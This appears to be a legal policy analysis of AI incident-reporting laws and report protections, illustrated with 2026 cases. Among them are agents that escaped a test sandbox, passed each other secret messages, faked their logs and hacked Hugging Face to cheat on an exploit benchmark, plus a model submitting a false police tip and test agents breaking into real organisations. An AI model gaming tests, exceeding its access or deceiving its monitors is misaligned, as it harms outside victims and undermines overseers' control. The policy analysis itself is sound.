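California's trigger had its first big test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. Mission Local (2026) reports that they escaped through a software flaw, left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

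The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents had inferred that the site might hold the answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, a period that included about two and a half days inside the company's systems. One flaw in Hugging Face's software exposed passwords and other credentials, and another let the agents run their own code. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part later that month.

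At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about most of the law's categories, since nobody was hurt, the agents did not take a frontier model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The deception category is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. Agents that fake their logs seem to fit, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. The state's best answer is probably that the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. Under SB 53 the developer makes that judgement first, so the state may never learn that the question arose if the developer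 decides not to report.

The result differs under the other texts. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have required a report, since agents that escape a sandbox and attack another company are out of control in any ordinary sense. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers models that obtain unauthorised access to systems, but it exempts some behaviour in tests, and OpenAI could have tried to argue that a hacking test is designed to produce such access.

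Falling below the reporting threshold did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit. California's attorney general sued on 16 November under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says every major laboratory has found the same problem. If the numbers are right, the state learned of dozens of incidents through an investigation that began only because one of them had become famous, rather than through reports under SB 53. OpenAI's own leaders have called for the law to be strengthened, according to Mission Local.

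### What counts as knowing

Each text must also specify when a company knows enough to report. Suppose an automated alert goes off at a developer on 1 March. On 3 March an engineer reads the logs and sees that an agent has reached an outside server and disrupted it, injuring someone. The security team confirms this on 10 March, and on 20 March the company's lawyers conclude that it meets the legal definition of an incident.

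California's clock starts when the developer "discovers" the critical safety incident, but the reporting section does not define "discovers". The report is due on 18 March if the engineer's reading of the logs is enough, or on 4 April if discovery means recognising that the event meets the legal definition. A company could defend the later date in good faith, particularly for the deception category, where it has to assess catastrophic risk before it can say that there was an incident.

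A "determination", the first of New York's two tests, is even easier to postpone, because the company decides when to make one. Under the second test, the 72 hours also run from the moment the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The engineer had those facts on 3 March, so the report is due on 6 March, even if the company's lawyers are still discussing the incident. Although the tests are joined by "or", the clock should start when the first of them is met, because the second test would have almost no effect if a company could wait for the later one. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by using only the second test.

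The AI Incident Reporting Act's phrase, "knows, or reasonably believes", is similar to the FRONTIER Act's wording but weaker. Read literally, it requires the company to hold a reasonable belief, so a company that had all the facts but avoided drawing a conclusion could argue that it believed nothing yet. In the example, the report might be due on 10 March if the engineer's belief counts as the company's, or on 17 March if the company held that belief only once the security team had confirmed it. Congress could fix this by using the FRONTIER Act's wording.

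None of these phrases makes clear whether an alert from an automated monitor counts as the company's knowledge. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI's systems detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. A two-hour delay would rarely determine whether a company met a 72-hour deadline, but it would matter if nobody read the alerts for two months.

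#### Companies that do not look

A reporting duty that depends on what a company believes does not cover a company that never gathers the facts, however the duty is worded. American courts sometimes treat a party as knowing something if it strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. That rule does not cover a developer that simply keeps poor records or reviews few of them, because the developer has no grounds for suspicion.

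The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police shows how long an incident can go undiscovered. The company had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

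The website's filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated testing and added a check for future tests. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, met them the next day and published a report on 9 October. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Anderson's Associated Press report, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

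Anthropic learned of the tip after 72 days, and the call to the police came nine days later. A reporting deadline applies only to those nine days. That delay would have met California's 15-day limit but missed every other American deadline in the table. However, none of the enacted American laws seems to have covered the tip, since it injured nobody. Even the AI Incident Reporting Act might not have covered it, because the model had done something its instructions did not rule out and had not obviously evaded oversight or got round a safeguard.

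Anthropic's hacking incidents followed a similar course. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that they did have access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner. If Anthropic had not decided to search its records, none of the clocks in the table would have started. A duty to review test logs within, say, 30 days would have revealed these cases sooner than cutting a reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

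SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, but not the date the developer discovered it, so an official cannot tell from the form alone whether the report came on time. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the discovery date, or an approximate period. The discovery date matters in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If that activity already supported a reasonable belief that the company had lost control of its agents, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have passed well before the attack in July. But the outside investigators had agreed to study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and not to examine how OpenAI had responded to what it knew.

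#### Reporting before the facts are complete

A short deadline forces a company to report before it understands what happened, and a mistaken early account could embarrass it later. California and New York address this by allowing a developer to file an amended report if it learns more, but they don't require it to. A first report describing a minor fault could therefore stand even after engineers had found a serious one.

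The AI Incident Reporting Act handles incomplete facts better. It requires only what the developer knows at the time, directs the Commerce Department to design its rules for cases where facts are missing, and requires further reports as material information emerges. The EU's Code is more structured. It calls for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The case for giving a company 15 days to report is weak if it can file a short first notice and correct it later.

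### Dangerous capabilities

Of the five texts, only the AI Incident Reporting Act would make a dangerous capability reportable in its own right. The Commerce Department would first decide which developers and models the law covers. Those developers would then have to report seven kinds of activity:

- A: a model attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
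- B: theft of model weights, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model trying to copy its own weights out without permission.
- C: capabilities that could materially help offensive hacking of important software or infrastructure.
- D: evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research.
- E: capabilities that could materially help people to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
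- F: near misses for any of the above.
- G: anything the department adds by regulation that relates to serious harm to national security or public safety.

It is harder to tell when a capability becomes reportable than whether a server has been hacked, because a capability is a matter of degree. For example, 10% of novices might complete a difficult step in making a pathogen without help, and 18% with a new model. In a second test, with better instructions to the model, 31% might succeed. Category E applies if the model provides "uplift" to people who would otherwise lack the ability, at a scale, speed or sophistication that could pose serious risks. The developer might decide that the model met this threshold at the first result, at the second, or at neither, and that choice determines whether and when its seven-day clock starts. The clock starts when the developer believes that reportable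 activity "has occurred", which is hard to apply to a capability because it doesn't occur on any particular day.

A regulator could make the trigger much clearer by tying it to a test result. For example, it could require a report within seven days of any result above a set score on a named test, or of a developer's own finding that a model has reached a danger level in its published safety framework. This rule could miss dangerous abilities that no named test measures, and it would give developers a reason to stop just short of the score. But a company could comply without first resolving a scientific dispute, and an official could check whether it had. The bill leaves room for this approach because it directs the department to describe the reportable categories clearly and minimize ambiguity.

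Category D has a different problem, which is that "unprompted" can be read in two ways. If it means that nobody requested the work, the category leaves out nearly all the evidence a company is likely to have, because researchers mostly find out whether a model can do AI research by asking it to do some. If it means only that nobody coached the model towards the result, the category covers a great deal of ordinary work at a frontier developer, though only where the company also believes the consequences for security or safety could be serious.

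#### Behaviour that appears only in tests

Category A exempts behaviour that meets three conditions: it came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. Safety researchers often try to make a model misbehave, for example by giving it a goal, telling it that it is about to be switched off and watching whether it resists. Without the exemption, laboratories would have to report every success in such an experiment to the government, and the most careful laboratories would file the most reports.

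The third condition is the hardest to apply. Researchers run these tests largely to learn how a model will behave after release, so a worrying result is usually at least weak evidence of that behaviour. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can say the scenario was artificial, and a regulator would find it hard to prove otherwise. The Hugging Face breach would raise the same dispute. A test of hacking skill is designed to elicit break-ins, but only of targets inside the sandbox, and the word "solely" makes the exemption narrow. The better reading is that the exemption would not apply once the agents left the test and attacked a real company.

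Outside the exemption, category A has no minimum level of seriousness. A coding assistant that falsely tells its user that it has run a test may be attempting to "deceive" an operator. The FRONTIER Act covers deception only where it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would exclude the coding assistant but might also exclude the first signs of something worse. A sensible compromise would be to require individual reports for serious cases and a periodic count of the rest.

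Categories C and E have no exemption for tests, and they would cover very little if they did. Because the bill also does not require developers to test, it gives them the reason to test less that Pfaff and Sanchirico described. The state laws avoid this effect only because they do not require prompt reports of capabilities. Instead, New York will require large frontier developers to send a summary, every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California has a similar confidential channel. These summaries arrive later than prompt reports would, but a routine filing draws less attention to any single result, so it probably discourages testing less.

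### Near misses and control incidents

Category F of the AI Incident Reporting Act covers near misses. A developer must report one if an incident was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but "only" circumstances unrelated to the developer's own safeguards prevented it. Suppose an agent steals the password to a hospital's network but can't get in because the hospital happened to change the password the night before. The developer must report this if the risk to public safety was serious enough. It would not have to if its own monitor had stopped the agent at the last step.

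This spares companies from reporting every time their safeguards worked, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry about a flood of trivial reports. But it also loses useful information. If a monitor stops an agent with a second to spare, the safeguard has worked, but other developers would still want to know how the agent got so far. The word "only" makes the exclusion too broad, since a developer can avoid reporting whenever a safeguard contributed to the outcome, even if the outcome was mostly luck. Aviation reporting would be much less useful if pilots left out every close call in which an alarm had sounded.

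Federal guidance adopted in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defines a near miss more broadly, as an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition applies whether luck or a safeguard prevented the harm.

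The incident in question is an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. It occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The incident need not cause harm. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies. The Philadelphia tip probably does too, because the agencies list unauthorised communications with outsiders as an example, and sending false evidence to the police breaks an implicit rule even if no instruction mentioned forms. However, one tip in a spam folder may not be "significant".

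"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an adversary directed. If an agent obeys commands that a criminal hid in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection, the result is not primarily a control incident. This exclusion suits researchers who want to study how agents go wrong by themselves, but it would leave a gap if it decided when a legal duty applies. A hospital suffers the same damage whether or not an adversary directed the agent, and in the first hours the developer may not know which happened.

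For now the definition triggers no duty. The guidance asks companies to share information on control incidents and near misses voluntarily, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no account of how the government would monitor compliance with the White House task force's demand for disclosure or punish a failure to comply. On 17 October, Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

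### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

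No AI incident law seems to have required the report. Nobody had suffered harm, no model had escaped and nobody had stolen any weights, so there was no critical safety incident under California law and no serious incident under Article 55. New York's law was not yet in force. The findings might eventually have appeared in California's summaries of catastrophic risk, but the state definitions of catastrophic risk cover expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not help with hacking. They do include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but finding a mathematical weakness during a test is not such an attack. The federal scheme of June 2026 for examining models before release and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September are both voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord,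 Executive Orders*, 2026).

The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have given each company seven days to report, starting when it reasonably believed its model could find flaws in the internet's cryptography. Such a model clearly falls under Category C, which covers capabilities that could materially help hacking of widely used digital infrastructure, including by discovering vulnerabilities. Neither company has published its dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether "promptly" meant less than a week.

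The two companies also had reasons to report that will not apply to every capability. The weaknesses are in systems that everyone uses, including the companies themselves, and only governments and standards bodies can organise their replacement. Neither company had to admit a failure when it told officials about them. Reporting is less comfortable for a developer that finds its model can help a novice make a pathogen, because the problem is in its own product and the obvious remedy is to delay the release.

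The National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to have carried on, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Under a mandatory reporting scheme, a developer would have to expect requests like this whenever it reported a capability, and a promise to keep the report out of court would not prevent them.

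## Keeping a report from being used against its author

A developer that filed a report under the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would give the government a written account of its own failure. Section 2(d) of the bill is meant to keep that account from becoming the main evidence in a lawsuit or the grounds for a fine. It provides four protections, with three exceptions. Whether a hospital harmed by the failure could still prove its case, and whether the government could use the report to shut down the model it describes, depends on a few words in the drafting.

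### The protections and the exceptions

Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The bill exempts everything developers submit under it and also overrides state and local disclosure laws. A journalist who asked the Commerce Department for a report on the hospital break-in would not get it. Commerce would still have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk. If the bill protected reports only from public disclosure laws, a plaintiff might also get one, because courts can order a party to hand over documents that the public has no right to see.

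Under the bill, a company that submits a document would also keep any legal privilege covering it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Ordinarily, a company that shows such a document to government investigators usually loses the right to withhold it from anyone else. The telephone company Qwest gave federal investigators about 220,000 pages of privileged documents, and in 2006 an appeals court refused to let it withhold them from its own investors. The provision preserves only privileges that already exist, so it would not protect an engineer's memo that never involved a lawyer.

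The strongest protection concerns discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests. A hospital suing the developer could not demand the report, or any material created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. No court or agency could admit these documents as evidence or otherwise use them against the developer. This applies in civil, criminal and administrative cases, but only those against the developer that filed the report. If patients sued the hospital instead, their lawyers could try to get the report from the developer as a third party. The wording also does not cover engineers and executives who are sued or prosecuted personally.

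Finally, the bill bars federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Commerce may pass a report to other agencies, including the police and the intelligence services, but the bill's restrictions then bind the agency that receives it.

The exceptions in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives override both the evidence rule and the use restriction:

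- Any agency may use the information "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety.
- Commerce may use it to check whether the developer met its reporting duty, and to enforce that duty.
- Anyone remains liable for the underlying incident if a claimant can establish liability from information obtained independently of the report.

The exception for enforcing the duty is simple to apply in most cases. If a report gives 12 April as the date of discovery and reached Commerce on 3 June, the department can use those two dates to penalise the delay. The exception is harder to apply if the developer lies. A false report breaks the bill's own rules, so Commerce could fine the developer. But lying to a federal agency is also a crime under a separate statute, and the exception covers only "the requirements of this section". Read literally, the bill might prevent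 prosecutors from showing a jury the false report. This is probably an oversight, and Congress could correct it by adding false statements to the exception.

### The documents behind one break-in

Suppose an agent breaks into the hospital's network on 3 March, and the developer's servers automatically record each command. On 12 April an engineer notices the commands and discusses them with colleagues in a chat channel. The security team spends three days writing an internal review that explains how the agent got past the company's monitor and recommends a fix. The company's lawyers draw on the review to draft the report, which goes to Commerce on 18 April. The hospital sues in the autumn.

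| Document | Could the hospital obtain it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Yes | The servers recorded them in the ordinary course of business, before anyone had thought of a report |
| Engineers' chat messages | Yes, in most cases | The engineers were diagnosing a fault |
| Internal review | Probably | It served to repair the monitor as well as to prepare the report |
| Email asking a lawyer whether the company is liable | No | Attorney-client privilege covers it |
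| Drafts of the report | No | The company created them only in order to report |
| The report | No | The bill protects it directly |

The facts themselves are not secret, so the hospital's lawyers can question the engineer under oath about what the agent did on 3 March, but not about what the company told Commerce. With the logs and her testimony, a well-funded hospital might prove most of its case.

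The internal review is the most important document because it explains the failure in plain language, and it also does the most to prevent another one. Under a "sole purpose" test, a review written partly to prevent another failure loses its protection. The bill's test depends on why the company created the document, so engineers could in principle read a protected analysis later without removing its protection. In practice, a court would take their reading it as a sign that the company had wanted it for repairs all along.

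A cautious developer would therefore commission two reviews. Its engineers would get a short one that listed the necessary changes and admitted as little as possible. Its lawyers would get a frank one, which they would use for the report and not share with the engineers.

#### What happened in data-breach investigations

Companies that suffer data breaches already try to keep their investigations within attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the blogger Dissent (2025) relays a list by Greenberg Traurig lawyers of four cases between 2020 and 2023 in which federal courts narrowed the protection for forensic reports. Capital One lost the first. It had hired its investigators before the breach and gave their report to about 50 employees and four regulators, so the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even if nobody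 had sued. The Greenberg Traurig lawyers now advise clients to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm.

Courts have been more willing to uphold privilege when a company hires two consultants, one to help with repairs and another to advise its lawyers. The Circuit Rider, a journal for lawyers, described three cases in which courts upheld privilege, including one over the breach at the retailer Target. In all three, the company kept its privilege by withholding the findings of the lawyers' consultant from the incident-response team repairing the system.

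Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how legal privilege affects investigations by interviewing lawyers and security, risk and insurance professionals about how companies respond to attacks. After a breach, companies now often call a lawyer first, who then coordinates everyone else, as the same researchers explained in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (2022). To keep the results confidential, these lawyers often tell the forensic firm not to recommend improvements, restrict its contact with the client's staff and limit who may see its conclusions. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) quotes the study's conclusion that such lawyers "frequently undermine the long-term cybersecurity of their clients and society more broadly".

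A companion study, *Lessons Lost* by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, drew on 69 expert interviews and data on commercial relationships, and tested its findings in an online workshop. Both studies are good evidence of what lawyers and investigators do, but they cannot show how many later breaches a fuller written report would have prevented, because they do not compare similar companies with and without a lawyer in charge.

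For AI, the findings support a statutory shield, because a company that can rely on one has less need to run its investigation through a law firm. But they also suggest that the shield in H.R. 9477 would work badly, because its sole-purpose test rewards the same separation of lawyers from engineers. According to the contents page of the Schwarcz article, courts deciding on privilege look at who hired the security firm, who supervised it, who paid it and who else it worked with. A judge applying the bill to an internal review would probably ask similar questions, and developers would organise their reviews accordingly.

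### When evidence is independent of the report

Suppose Commerce reads the report and calls the hospital to warn it that an agent has stolen its passwords. The exception for responding to risks allows the call. The hospital searches its own records, finds traces of the agent and sues the developer. It has never seen the report, but would not have known to look without it. This is derivative use, in which a report leads to other evidence that is then used against the reporter.

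The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Kastigar v. United States*. Prosecutors had obtained an order giving several grand jury witnesses immunity, but the witnesses still refused to testify. They argued that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination entitled them to complete immunity from prosecution for anything they discussed. The court ruled that a narrower immunity was enough if it barred prosecutors from using the testimony or any evidence derived from it. If the government later charged such a witness, it would have to prove that its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

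It can be very hard to prove that a prosecution made no use of testimony given under immunity. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress on television in 1987 under immunity. Prosecutors tried to avoid hearing what he said and sealed much of their evidence beforehand. An appeals court still set aside his convictions in 1990 because the trial judge had not checked thoroughly enough whether the broadcasts had influenced the witnesses against him. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

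Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, so the Constitution doesn't require Congress to protect AI developers from evidence derived from their reports. It is unclear whether H.R. 9477 does so anyway. The immunity statute in *Kastigar* bars evidence "directly or indirectly derived" from the testimony, and the bill contains no such phrase, which suggests that its sponsor wanted weaker protection. But the bill forbids parties to "otherwise" use the report in a case against the developer, and it preserves liability only where the claimant can establish it "independently of the report". A developer would argue that evidence from a search prompted by the report is not independent of it.

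The hospital should win that argument. Its records existed before the report did, and it was entitled to look at them. If the developer's reading prevailed, each warning Commerce gave a victim would damage the victim's claim, and officials would have to choose between protecting the hospital's patients and preserving its case. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says a claimant's own records count as independent, whatever prompted the search.

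The bill also leaves open who must prove that evidence is independent of the report. *Kastigar* puts the burden on the government, and a judge in a criminal case against a developer might well do the same. In a civil case, a court might put it on the hospital, because claimants must prove their cases and courts often require whoever relies on an exception to show that it applies. But the hospital could hardly prove that its evidence is independent of a report it has never seen.

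The burden of proof could undo much of the law's deterrent effect. In the earlier example of a $100 million claim, the hospital had a 40% chance of winning with independent evidence. If it also had to show where every piece of evidence came from, its chance might fall to 10%. Reporting would then cost the developer an average of $15 million, including $5 million in expenses, while keeping quiet would cost an average of $30 million even without a fine. The developer would report, but incidents would cost it half as much as when it could hide them.

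A fairer rule would divide the burden of proof according to who has seen the report. A developer that objected to a private claimant's evidence would have to show that the evidence came from the report. An agency that held the report and wanted to bring a case would have to show that its own evidence came from a separate source. It could do this by keeping its enforcement staff away from the reports and recording what they knew and when.

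### Whether a report can lead to a model's withdrawal

A developer may care less about lawsuits than about losing the right to sell its model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

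According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. It described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

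The Commerce Department based the order on export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order novel for treating an AI model as an item subject to export controls and for treating remote access to the model as an export. The department had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

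The episode is no evidence that the government punishes developers for reporting, because Anthropic had not reported the jailbreak. Mayer Brown cites public reports that another American company had raised the matter with senior officials. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, declined to confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that no other department had reviewed it because the law did not require a review.

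The Anthropic export controls directive shows how quickly the Commerce Department can take a model off the market, and how little it has to explain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters are normally private, which leaves the industry guessing what threat the government has in mind. Under H.R. 9477, developers would report jailbreaks and their models' hacking skills to the same department.

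The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The department kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments, so it can enforce the company's reporting duty. The protections in H.R. 9477 do not apply because the bill is not law.

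#### The same order under H.R. 9477

If the bill had been law and Anthropic had reported the jailbreak itself, the company would have argued that an order forbidding most of the world to use a product is plainly regulation, and that the use restriction therefore prevented Commerce from basing such an order on the report. Commerce would have replied that it was preventing a risk to national security. Commerce would probably have won, because under the exception "nothing in this paragraph" may limit the use of information for that purpose, and the use restriction is in the same paragraph.

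Anthropic's best answer would be that this reading leaves the use restriction with almost no effect, since a regulator can describe almost any action as preventing a risk. Courts dislike readings that make part of a statute pointless. A judge could give effect to both provisions by separating punishment from prevention. The government could then use a report to stop something dangerous that was still happening, but not to fine a developer for what it had done. This is the most sensible reading of the bill, and it would still have allowed the June order.

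A complete ban on officials using reports to withdraw models would be hard to defend. If a developer reported that its model was helping someone make a nerve agent, officials would have to leave the model running until they learned the same thing from another source. The government wants reports of dangerous capabilities largely so it can act on them.

The exception sets no minimum level of risk and no procedure. In the earlier example, the developer stopped testing its model for hacking skills once a report would cost it more than 15 times the price of the test. Losing a flagship product for nearly three weeks would cost far more than that. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring Commerce to give written reasons, to explain why a narrower step would not be enough, and to go before a judge within two weeks if it wanted the order to continue. A developer that had fixed the problem before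 reporting it could then show the judge the fix. A report could still lead to a withdrawal, but the outcome would depend on the facts in the report, so an honest developer could estimate it before filing.

### How other reporting laws divide the protections

| Law | Public-records requests | Use as evidence | Use by regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Exempt | Barred in cases against the reporter | Barred, except to respond to risks or enforce the duty |
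| California, SB 53 | Exempt | No rule | No rule |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Exempt | Barred in all proceedings | Barred if the report is the only source |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempt | No general bar in private lawsuits | Barred for lawful activities |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Exempt | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Does not excuse records that other laws require |

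#### California and New York

California's SB 53 shields reports from public disclosure but gives them little other protection. The text on Counsel Stack exempts them from the state's Public Records Act but lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The section doesn't limit what recipients may do with a report or bar its use in court. If OpenAI had filed an SB 53 report, the attorney general who sued the company over the Hugging Face breach could have used it in his complaint.

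New York modelled the RAISE Act closely on California's SB 53, and it too seems to protect reports only through confidentiality, with no rule against using them as evidence. Developers in both states therefore have to word their reports as if a plaintiff might read them. A truthful report can still be very brief, since SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

#### The federal cyber laws

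H.R. 9477 borrows heavily from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. CIRCIA will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. CIRCIA's text in the U.S. Code has the same "sole purpose" test for related documents, and also states explicitly that all other documents remain open to discovery, which the AI bill only implies.

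CIRCIA is drafted more carefully than the AI bill, H.R. 9477, in several places. It bars the report from any proceeding, whoever the defendant is, so patients suing a hospital could not obtain it from a third party. Regulators may not use information they obtained "solely" through a report, which makes clear that they may act on the same facts if they learn them from another source. They may also use reports when writing general cybersecurity rules. H.R. 9477 has no such provision, and a developer might argue that a new rule based on its report was a forbidden attempt to regulate the developer.

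CIRCIA and H.R. 9477 differ most in how they treat companies that don't report. Under CIRCIA, the agency can subpoena such a company and pass what it learns to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it, so a company that waits for the subpoena may lose the protection it would have had by reporting on time. H.R. 9477 also lets Commerce issue subpoenas, but its use restriction covers all information "submitted under this section". A developer that hid an incident could claim that this includes records it surrendered under a subpoena, and so get the same protection as one that reported. Copying CIRCIA's rule on subpoenas would close this gap.

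CIRCIA's protections also suit the companies that report under it better than they would suit AI developers. A company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of a crime. Hoefer, drawing on the federal guidance, points out that in an AI control incident the developer's own system is the source of the trouble. Shielding a hospital's report of a break-in does little harm to other victims, but if a developer's AI agent broke in, shielding the developer's report would deprive the hospital of evidence.

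Nobody yet knows how well CIRCIA's protections work, because mandatory reporting has not begun. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). It is expected to take effect early in 2027 (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

Sharing under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is voluntary, and the Act covers narrower material, mainly the technical signs of an attack and ways of defending against it. The U.S. Code forbids governments to use this material to regulate a company's "lawful activities", so the ban does not protect illegal conduct. If OpenAI had sent other companies the technical signature of the Hugging Face attack, the Act would probably have covered the message, but it would not have covered an analysis of why OpenAI's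 own sandbox failed.

The Act has lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has revived it for a few months at a time. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), it is in force until 11 December 2026, and the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035.

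Industry groups had warned that companies would stop sharing if the legal protection lapsed, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had only a limited effect. This is weak evidence against the value of protection, because the lapse was short, most companies expected Congress to end it, and sharing the signature of somebody else's attack is much less embarrassing than describing one's own mistake. A law that keeps expiring is still a poor model for AI, since a developer writing a candid report needs to know that the protection will exist when a lawsuit comes to trial several years later.

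#### The Patient Safety Act

Hospitals have the longest experience with this kind of protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can voluntarily send reports of medical errors to specialised organisations, which study them and suggest improvements. The Act protects the material a hospital assembles for this purpose, including its analyses of what went wrong. It does not protect medical records or other original records, so an injured patient can still find out what the doctors did.

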